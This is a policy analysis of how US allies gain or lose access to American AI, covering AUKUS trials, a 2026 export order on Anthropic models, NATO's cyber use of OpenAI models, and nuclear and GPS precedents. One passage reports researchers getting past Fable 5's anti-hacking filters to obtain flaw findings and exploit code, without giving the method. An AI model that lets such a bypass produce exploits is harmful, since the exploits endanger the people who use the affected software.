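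The rule also restricts know-how directly. One company asked whether the exemption covers an American firm that advises Australia's defense department on classified intelligence electronics, using only information that Australia supplies. The State Department said no, even if no American hardware or data changes hands, because it wants a say in how American expertise is used. An AUKUS partner that makes something with American technical data received under the exemption also needs American permission to send it to a fourth country.

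The clearest case of shared AI is a set of algorithms for finding submarines. Patrol aircraft drop sonobuoys, floating devices that radio back underwater sound, and crews search the recordings for submarines. The three countries jointly developed algorithms that analyze data from all their sonobuoys, and in July 2025 they ran them on an Australian P-8A aircraft for the first time, according to the Australian Department of Defence. The department reports that the algorithms find and identify submarines faster than human operators alone, but gives no figures. Recordings of foreign submarines are scarce and secret, so sharing them may be as valuable as sharing the software.

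Most of the other work has joined up separate national systems:

- At a trial in Britain in April 2023, drones and ground vehicles from the three countries searched for military targets as one swarm. The US Department of War called it the first use of jointly developed AI on the partners' autonomous systems. The teams also exchanged AI models and retrained some in flight.
- In October 2024 operators in Australia steered vehicles off the American coast, and operators in the US steered vehicles off Australia.
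- In late 2025 more than 200 people tested around 30 systems on Australia's east coast, and in March 2026 the partners shared drone data through a joint command hub in southern England.
- A further trial of crewed and autonomous vessels took place off California in October 2026, as Singsit (2026), in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, reported.

The 2023 exchange did transfer model weights between governments, but the models were small ones that recognize vehicles in camera images. They were far from the frontier, and a modest team can train them.

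### Trials, money and a first project

In 2025, the United States Studies Centre, a think tank at the University of Sydney, called Pillar II "a solution in search of a problem", arguing that the governments had picked technologies before deciding what they needed them for. Pillar II had no dedicated budget, and Britain had replaced its entire Pillar II team, while Australia's submarine agency had more than 550 employees. The center acknowledged that classified work might be going better than outsiders could see.

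AUKUS ministers answered their critics on 30 May 2026 by announcing a first "signature project" on payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries due to start in 2027. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the project "hugely significant" and promised "real money", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026). Britain pledged £150 million. The British defense secretary, John Healey, largely conceded the critics' point, saying that AUKUS had "talked too much and delivered too little."

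The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) describes two phases of the project. In the first, each country develops a different type of payload that fits all three countries' vehicles. In the second, they will design and produce payloads together, but the fact sheet gives no date for this. A partner can plug in another's sensor without learning how to make it, so the first phase should spread the ability to use payloads much more than the ability to produce them. A test in September 2026 worked the same way, with Britain firing a heavyweight torpedo that the US and Australia had developed from Excalibur, an undersea drone built in Plymouth.

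Later assessments have been more favorable but still conditional. In September, Edel wrote in *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026) that the partners had built "scaffolding" and now had to show that it could bear weight. In December, Bryce Barros argued in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) that successful experiments do not by themselves get equipment to soldiers. He would measure Pillar II by the time from an agreed need to the first equipment in service, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

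By that measure, the critics still have the stronger case. After five years, the sonar algorithms are the best candidate for technology that crews use in ordinary work, but the public evidence for them comes from an exercise. The new project addresses the complaint about money, but nobody can judge its results before 2027.

### Newer AI partnerships

On 22 September 2026 Britain announced the "launch of work" with the US on an AI and autonomy partnership. It pairs Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with Stanley's office at the Pentagon, to speed up AI systems that work together and to protect sea lanes and airspace (UK Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026). The British government has published no timetable, budget or list of projects (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). Both offices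 exist to get AI to the armed forces quickly, and neither trains frontier models. Their work will probably resemble a March 2026 agreement in which the two countries set common data standards for counter-drone equipment (Scher, *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*, 2026).

Britain's agreement with Ukraine, signed a month earlier, is more specific about AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) promises jointly developed models and secure ways to share data and computing power, but it is not legally binding. Ukraine mainly contributes data. British researchers get access to the Avengers AI Labs database, which holds millions of observations of tanks, artillery and drones from cameras and sensors in combat zones, according to Army Technology. A joint "AI cell" of engineers, academics and soldiers will work with it. As with the F-2, the junior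 partner has something the richer one cannot get elsewhere, and British engineers will learn by training models on the data.

The US and Japan signed a research arrangement called SAMURAI in September 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *United States and Japan launch SAMURAI initiative to advance AI safety*. It covers runtime assurance for uncrewed aircraft, in which a simple, well-tested program monitors the AI flying the aircraft and takes over if the AI is about to break a safety limit. The two countries can develop that program together without either one revealing the AI it monitors.

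| Arrangement | Data | Interfaces | Narrow models | Frontier weights or training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS Pillar II | Sonar recordings | Common control systems and standards | Submarine detection, target recognition | None known |
| UK-US partnership (2026) | No details yet | Promised | No details yet | None known |
| UK-Ukraine partnership (2026) | Battlefield images | Planned, to NATO standards | Planned | None known |
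| US-Japan SAMURAI | No details published | Safety monitor for AI pilots | Not the stated aim | None known |

### Frontier weights and training methods

No defense pact is publicly known to share the weights of a frontier model or the methods for training one. The closest is a research agreement between Britain, the US and Canada. The UK government's *UK, US and Canada to collaborate on cybersecurity and AI research* describes it as covering "methodologies, algorithms, capabilities and tools". Its best-known project trains AI agents to defend computer networks, so the partners do share training methods, but for specialized agents rather than frontier models.

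Governments could have shared more in secret than is publicly known. The three AUKUS governments exchange classified material every day, and an intelligence agency could in principle give an ally a copy of a model that the agency runs. But the chance that a government has already given an ally the weights of a frontier model is probably below one in ten. Private companies own the models, and a defense ministry can share only what it holds or what its contracts allow. Sharing the weights would mean the companies lose control of their most valuable asset, and allies who want to use a model can usually buy hosted access, as NATO has.

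At least one ally has gained training know-how through a company rather than a defense pact. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and engineers there help to train Google's Gemini models. Some of the world's most experienced AI engineers therefore work in Britain, but Google owns the chips and the weights. To build its own frontier model, the British government would have to hire those engineers away from Google and then find the compute.

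## Which allies get to use American frontier models?

Allied governments mostly get American frontier models the way businesses do, by paying for hosted access. Until 2026 a new model usually went on sale to allies and Americans at about the same time. Then the models became good enough at breaking into computer systems that American developers, and soon the American government, began choosing who could use the strongest ones.

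### Anthropic picks its partners

In early April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic kept the model from the public because attackers could also use it to find weaknesses. By the beginning of June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that at first only a few allied governments, including Britain's, could run their own evaluations.

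On June 2 Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, but did not name them. Capital Brief, citing the *Financial Times*, listed all four of America's Five Eyes partners, eight European countries, Japan, South Korea and India. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access too.

India and Switzerland are on that list and have no defense treaty with the United States, though the list otherwise looks like one of allies. Anthropic's criterion was how much damage an attack could do, and it estimated that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Companies whose software matters that much are mostly in rich countries, and most rich countries are American allies, so this criterion could have produced nearly the same list even if Anthropic ignored alliances. Anthropic also expected many other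 developers to have models this capable within 6 to 12 months, which would make early access valuable mainly as a head start for defenders.

Allies could not always use a model when their access was announced. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA would join the project. But Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* (2026) reported that the agency still had no working access in early June, after several rounds of talks since April.

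### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public and has strong filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer filters and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model, wherever that person was. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and said that its other models would stay available.

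The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from China's Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though the Commerce Department's testing center later agreed that Fable 5's filters were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order cut British and French users off from an ability they could still get from a Chinese company.

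### Can using a model be an export?

American export law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, so an export order could cover foreign engineers in Anthropic's offices.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a license for particular exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). This letter covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

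Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and nobody had used it to require a license worldwide.

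Treating remote use as an export was the larger change, because the weights never leave the host's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Even the Diffusion Rule had not restricted hosted access. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote use, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power.

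One practical argument for the government is that a foreign intelligence service doesn't need a model's weights if the hosted model will write working attack code for it. That is a good reason for Congress to grant the power, but it doesn't show that the department already had it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department lifted it after 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide the case. In November it used a more conventional method to control remote use by Chinese companies, requiring licenses for the chips that go into the data centers they rent. But it could try the June approach again without a new law or a vote among allies.

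### No early exception for allies

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from June 15 to 17, when the models had been offline for three days. The researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026) that the six governments other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset" at the different treatment. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure and the order as a wake-up call, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

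Reuters, citing three diplomats, reported that G7 leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, but the scheme was still under discussion.

On June 26, Lutnick granted the first exemption, which allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). All of them were American, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. A French engineer could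 therefore use Mythos 5 again at one of those organizations, but not at France's own cyber agency.

On June 30 the department lifted the order altogether, having made no early exception for any NATO or Five Eyes ally. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, so Britain regained access on the same day as Brazil. American organizations got access to Mythos 5 first, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its foreign partners.

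Allied complaints probably had little to do with the reversal. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and had promised to tell the government about malicious use and give it early access to major new models. American businesses had also lost a product they were paying for, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. By contrast, the McMahon Act of 1946 cut off no American customers, and Britain waited twelve years for weapon designs.

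That protection was an accident, because it depended on Anthropic being unable to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to, it could have obeyed the order by cutting off only foreigners, and there would have been fewer complaints in the United States. Developers that add identity checks to keep criminals away from their models will also make it easier for Washington to cut off allies without cutting off Americans.

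### The rules since July

President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework under which developers may offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The White House reportedly shortened the period from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House.

Developers have had less freedom than "voluntary" suggests. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, after telling the government who was taking part. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick, in his letter lifting the order on Anthropic, reserved the right to bring back the license requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

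Outsiders know little about how this system works. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the White House was agreeing on secret safety measures with developers and that lawmakers had attacked its "ad-hoc" approach. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. That month the Commerce Department removed the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, which had a published list of favored countries. There now appears to be no published American rule on how an ally can qualify for early access.

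An ally therefore gets a restricted model if the developer offers it and Washington doesn't object. Britain's experience shows how unreliable that access is. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's filters before the June launch. Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving the institute access for pre-release testing, although similar American organizations had it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays the *Financial Times*. The reports that the White House had blocked British testing of advanced models and then relented came a month later. It isn't clear whether Anthropic acted on its own in September or anticipated what Washington wanted.

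### NATO becomes a heavy user

NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after the order ended. Stanciuc expected the dispute over access to be confined to informal conversations, and the published declaration supports this. The leaders declared that they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". The sentence does not name a supplier or promise any member access to a particular model.

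A shared cloud would let allied forces store and process data on common systems. It would make them less dependent on Washington only if developers installed model weights in data centers that NATO controls, and the declaration does not mention weights.

The clearest evidence of routine allied use came in November, when OpenAI described its arrangement with the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs much of the alliance's computing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the agency gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, and NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a fragment of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

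The figure of 300 billion tokens a month is less dramatic than it looks, because an AI agent typically rereads its record of a task at every step. If a typical task takes 100 steps and the record averages 100,000 tokens, one task uses ten million tokens, and 300 billion would cover about 30,000 tasks a month, or a thousand a day. The figure is also a peak, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say which months it covers. Even so, a few demonstrations would not use that much, so it is much better evidence of ordinary use than the November exercise, in which NATO operators built AI agents over five days. In early December, DiMolfetta and Konkel's *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (2026) also reported that the alliance was using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

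European agencies also have access, including ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and fixes are out for all four. In a wider test, ENISA and the EU's computer emergency team used several developers' models to review the source code of 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers confirmed about 84 of the 88 suspected flaws (95 percent), an impressive rate given that many automated tools overwhelm maintainers with false alarms. But the test didn't cover running systems, where defenders also have to work out which flaws an attacker could reach.

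Ukraine's digital ministry uses the same OpenAI program to defend civilian infrastructure, although Ukraine is not a NATO member. As with Glasswing, developers seem to give more weight to need and trust than to treaty membership when they choose partners. The Commerce Department, by contrast, used nationality as its test in June.

None of these arrangements is known to involve handing over model weights. Use of frontier AI has spread quickly among allied cyber defenders, but OpenAI or the US government could still end it.

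### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A second dispute complicates Anthropic's position as a supplier to allies. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Chatham House, Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation. Thomas and colleagues explain that contractors may not use its models in their work for the US military.

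Courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

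The designation does not bind allied defense ministries, and NATO reportedly gained access to Anthropic's strongest model while it was in force. Companies that work for both allied and American militaries are in a harder position. A British firm that uses Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for the Ministry of Defence would presumably have to keep it out of any work on an American contract. A firm that makes parts for the F-35 may find it simplest to use another AI supplier for everything. An ally that builds its military software around Claude could also have trouble connecting that software to joint projects run by American contractors.

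The court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An allied ministry could draw the same conclusion about any American developer, and would also worry that Washington can give that developer orders.

The administration has also put pressure on developers over the limits they set. Chatham House reports that a June 5 directive ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. Europeans had assumed that American AI-enabled weapons would follow principles the allies had agreed on, according to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank International Centre for Defence and Security. A European ministry that wants a supplier with firm limits on autonomous weapons may now have to choose one that the Pentagon is trying to push out of its own supply chain.

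US intelligence agencies have been less strict. Chatham House writes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. So the designation is a poor guide to whether the US government trusts the models, and better evidence of what can happen to a supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms.

Allied armed forces have already experienced this kind of dependence with satellites. The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (2026) cites Ukraine's reliance on SpaceX's Starlink network and its military version, Starshield, for battlefield communications.

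### Poland with and without access

Poland is a treaty ally without special privileges. It fell under the Diffusion Rule's caps, and it was not among the countries named in the press when Glasswing expanded. Still, its national cyber agency now has access to OpenAI's models.

On a normal day, the agency's staff can ask a model to read the source code of a hospital booking system, list likely flaws, test whether they are real and draft fixes. They can have AI agents review suspicious network activity overnight. As a NATO member, Poland also benefits when the alliance's agency finds flaws in shared systems. For defensive work like this, a Polish analyst may be nearly as well equipped as an American one, except for models that only American organizations can use.

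Washington could repeat the June order against OpenAI's newest model. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June. If OpenAI's did too, the agency in Warsaw could move its work to one of them or to another developer's model, with some loss of quality and a few days of adjustment. An order covering every American-hosted model would do far more damage, but it is much less likely because it would reduce the whole industry's foreign revenue.

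| What the Polish agency has | After an order on one developer's newest model | After an order on all American hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes already installed | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Flaw reports and code the model wrote | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Agents built on the model | Moves them to an older or rival model | Loses them until it has a replacement |
| Search for new flaws | Continues, somewhat less effectively | Continues only with non-American or open-weight models |
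| Staff who know how to work with agents | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Ability to train a frontier model | Never had it | Never had it |

Much of what the agency keeps after a cutoff loses value with time. A fix stays useful, but new software brings new flaws, and attackers would still have whatever models they were using before. An 18-day cutoff like the one in June would probably cause a backlog, while a year-long one could leave Polish networks noticeably weaker than American ones.

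The main fallback is an open-weight model. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about twenty H200 chips, so a national agency could afford to run a copy. However, Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models in July's simulated network attack. The agency would also have to decide whether to trust a Chinese model with the details of Polish security flaws. Running the model on its own machines, cut off from the internet, would remove most of the risk of leaks, but the agency would still need to check the code the model wrote for weaknesses. If the agency had not set up the system before the cutoff, it might still be installing the servers when American access came back.

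## Do allies who depend on another country's technology build their own?

If Washington cut off its models again, the agency in Warsaw could fall back on an open-weight model. Poland could also join other European countries in building a model that Washington cannot switch off. Allies are probably more likely to build their own models when they trust the supplier less. American allies have already faced this choice with nuclear weapons and satellite navigation.

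### Protection instead of a bomb

Many American allies have no nuclear weapons and rely instead on a promise that the United States will defend them, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. No court can enforce that promise, so an ally in danger may want its own nuclear weapons as well, in case the United States breaks it.

Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, counts about thirty states that at least considered getting nuclear weapons after 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. Five of 14 NATO members had considered it by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Protection often failed to stop allies from wanting the bomb, but the count doesn't show that protection makes states want it, because American allies were richer on average and Moscow controlled its allies more tightly.

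West Germany had one of the strongest security guarantees the United States has ever given, with a treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Its leaders still pursued a bomb, on and off, between 1954 and 1969. Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that reassurance alone could not have stopped them. The United States had to threaten to withdraw its protection if West Germany went ahead, and promise to keep protecting it if it stopped. The threat worked because West Germany could not defend itself without American troops.

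Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds this convincing and adds that 12 of America's 27 Cold War clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons despite American protection. He also says it is unclear how much reassurance is enough. When President Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, a planned fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, West Germany became interested in a bomb again, even though American troops had stayed.

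South Korea's nuclear weapons program began soon after the American security guarantee weakened. In 1970 President Nixon announced that one American division would leave South Korea, and that August President Park Chung-hee's government set up two bodies to oversee an eventual weapons program. The number of American tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea had not changed, so Lanoszka concludes that the troops had reassured Seoul more than the weapons had.

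American officials detected the program by the end of 1974. The Ford administration threatened to cut off American financing for a nuclear power plant, got France to withdraw its help with plutonium reprocessing, and assured Park that the troops would stay. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. South Korea was easy to pressure because its weapons work had barely started and it depended on the US for reactors and fuel. President Carter then proposed withdrawing all American ground troops, and South Korean violations of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s.

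Taiwan also resumed its nuclear weapons work. The United States shut down suspicious nuclear work there in the 1970s, ended its defense treaty with the island in 1980, and had to intervene again in 1988 after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist working for the CIA defected.

France built its own nuclear weapons. It had NATO's protection from 1949, but in 1954 the United States declined to rescue a besieged French army in Vietnam, and in 1956 it forced France and Britain to abandon their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's integrated command in 1966. The bomb seemed to restore France's independence, though Badalassi and Gloriant call that independence partly illusory. Still, France had its own reactors and plutonium plant, so the United States had no loan or fuel contract it could threaten to withdraw. Lanoszka notes that France, unlike Britain, does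 not need American technical help to maintain its weapons.

*US security assurances and nuclear weapon proliferation* (2024) describes France as the only protected state of its kind to choose an independent deterrent, and warns that doubts about American commitment could lead others to do the same. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, reports that debates about national nuclear weapons have intensified in Europe and Asia. In 2023, South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke of his country's capacity to build a bomb.

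### What the statistics add

Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) combines a statistical comparison of many countries with a case study of South Korea. It finds that security guarantees make the countries that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. In a draft paper, the political scientist Neil Narang found that allies with more precise and more institutionalized treaties spend less on defense and are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

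In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Dan Reiter tested three parts of security guarantees separately. Reiter found strong evidence that hosting foreign nuclear weapons reduces a country's motive to build its own, only very limited evidence that being in an alliance does, and no evidence that hosting foreign troops does.

Reiter's result for troops seems to contradict Lanoszka's account of South Korea. Both could be right if a steady troop presence makes little difference on average but a sudden withdrawal frightens the ally. A comparison of countries with and without foreign troops could miss that effect. The statistics would also understate how well guarantees work, because a great power gives its firmest guarantees to the allies in most danger, and those allies have the most reason to want a bomb.

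A guarantee can also be too credible. According to *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, allies who believe that their protector would use nuclear weapons may fear being dragged into a nuclear war. They may then distance themselves from their protector or build up their own forces.

### Allied pilots, American bombs

NATO nuclear sharing lets allies help deliver American nuclear bombs without controlling them. The United States keeps roughly a hundred of these bombs, by public estimates, at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American soldiers guard them, and most of the host countries train their own pilots to drop them. Using them in a war would require approval from both the US president and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. A host government could refuse to let its pilots fly, but it could not use the bombs alone.

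The United States used to have looser control over the nuclear weapons it kept with allies. In 1960, visiting members of Congress found allied jets on alert, carrying American nuclear bombs, with only one American sentry on guard. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in 1962.

If Reiter is right, weapons on an ally's soil reassure it more than a treaty does. The closest AI equivalent would be an American model running in an allied government's data center, with the weights encrypted so that the ally could use but not copy them. Washington could stop updating the model but could not shut it off overnight unless it had been designed to allow that. The Nuclear Planning Group also gives allies a formal say in how NATO would use nuclear weapons. Allies had no comparable say when the Commerce Department issued its order in June 2026.

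### Why Europe paid for a second GPS

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and let everyone use it free. It deliberately blurred the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 meters until May 2000, and kept the ability to do so again. Washington turned the blurring off for most of the 1991 Gulf War crisis because many of its own soldiers carried civilian receivers, although Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* cites that war as an example of blurring. *GPS versus Galileo*, a US Air Force study from the 2000s, found that the United States had never withdrawn GPS, or degraded it beyond the usual level, in a war or crisis. Europe was therefore reacting to the possibility that the United States might do so.

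European governments first hoped for an international civilian system under the United Nations, but the United States would not give up control of GPS. In 1994 the European Commission proposed a European effort. The Air Force study lists the motives as better performance, independence and business opportunities. GPS came with no guarantee of service, and in 2000 satellite faults left parts of Oklahoma, Kansas and Nebraska without a signal for 18 minutes. The think tank CSIS (2004) judged that the fundamental reason was political, including some distrust of the United States. It reports that the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without Galileo, the European system, Europe would become an "American vassal".

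US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote to his European counterparts, apparently to block Europe's Galileo satellite navigation project, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*. His deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, warned in a letter quoted by TerraDaily that Galileo's signals would overlap with a new military GPS signal. The overlap would make it harder for American forces to deny satellite navigation to an enemy while keeping their own. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004, when the EU agreed to change its signal.

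The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) reports that in 2000 the Commission planned to spend €3.3 billion on Galileo and start commercial service in 2008. It also reports that talks with private investors stalled in 2007, member states held up decisions to protect their national industries, and the estimated cost of development and testing rose from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion. The auditors later put Galileo's total cost at about $11 billion, according to ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget*. The open service began in 2016, 22 years after the Commission's proposal and 21 years after GPS became fully operational. Wall reported in *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips* that the encrypted service for governments, the part most useful to armies and police, would not be ready until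 2026.

Galileo lets Europe produce satellite navigation as well as use it. More than five billion smartphone users now rely on it, according to ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service*. It duplicates GPS, but receivers that use both systems get a more accurate position, especially between tall buildings. Galileo's delay until 2016 did little harm because satellite navigation was not advancing every few months, but a frontier AI model that arrived even two years late would be far behind.

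### What the national AI programs have bought

After the June order, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. But governments had launched most of their AI programs before June, so the order can't have prompted those. Governments also wanted growth, prestige and models that work well in their own languages.

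Most of the figures in this table come from Woodward and Rogoyski. The Japanese, Korean and Indian figures come from government announcements and press reports published between 2024 and early 2026, so they may be out of date. India and the Gulf states are American partners but have no mutual-defense treaties with the United States.

| Program | Money | Compute | Best-known models |
|---|---|---|---|
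| European Union | €200 billion target, public and private | Four or five planned sites with about 100,000 chips each | Mistral's models, many of them open-weight |
| Britain | £2 billion for public compute, £500 million for domestic firms | Public capacity up from 2 to 21 exaFLOPS in a year | Open-weight national model due in late 2026 |
| Japan | About ¥1 trillion ($6.5 billion) over five years, as reported | About 6,000 chips in its main public AI computer | Preferred Networks' PLaMo |
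| South Korea | About 530 billion won ($380 million) for national models | 260,000 Nvidia chips promised to government and companies | SK Telecom's A.X K1, LG's K-EXAONE |
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since 2024 | Five-gigawatt campus planned | Falcon |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned | 2,200 megawatts planned | ALLaM, for Arabic |
| India | About $1.2 billion | About 38,000 chips | Sarvam's models for Indian languages |

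The headline sums are a poor guide to who could train a frontier model. The Emirati total includes investments abroad, and American companies will operate much of the planned campus. All the EU's planned sites together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, which already has about 550,000. Britain's £2 billion is too little to buy one cluster of 100,000 chips. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what such a cluster needs.

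The programs also depend heavily on the United States, even though they are meant to reduce that dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, which found that about 70 percent of the sovereign AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. The Center concludes that a country that leaves American cloud companies for its own data centers mostly becomes dependent on American chips and hardware instead.

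South Korea has made one of the most direct attempts to produce a strong national model. In 2025 its government chose five teams to build models from scratch, aiming for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, and planned to drop the weakest teams along the way. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because its entry used an image-reading component from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models.

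### Running models at home

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that small and middle powers should stop trying to match the frontier and aim to control how they run models. A determined state can always build last year's model, they reason, but keeping up with the frontier gets more expensive each year. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Meanwhile, a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026.

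Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that outside estimates of training compute are usually too high. If he is right, the billion-dollar projection may be too high as well. A cheaper training run would still leave a country like Japan short of experiments and experienced staff.

The strategy that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend has several layers:

- Governments negotiate access with the supplier state, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies.
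- They build data centers at home that can run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
- They adapt open-weight models to national languages and needs, for a few million dollars each.
- They pay for their own testing institutes and train people to run the systems, for tens of millions a year.
- Small states pool their money in regional computing centers, and everyone keeps up ordinary security work such as patching, which still stops most attacks.

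For critical services, they advise using at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, plus an open-weight model on domestic machines, and practicing switching between them. A European defense ministry is unlikely to accept the Chinese supplier. The rest of the advice is an inexpensive way to prepare for another disruption like the one in June. A presidential memorandum that month directed US national-security agencies to use several suppliers and keep control of their systems.

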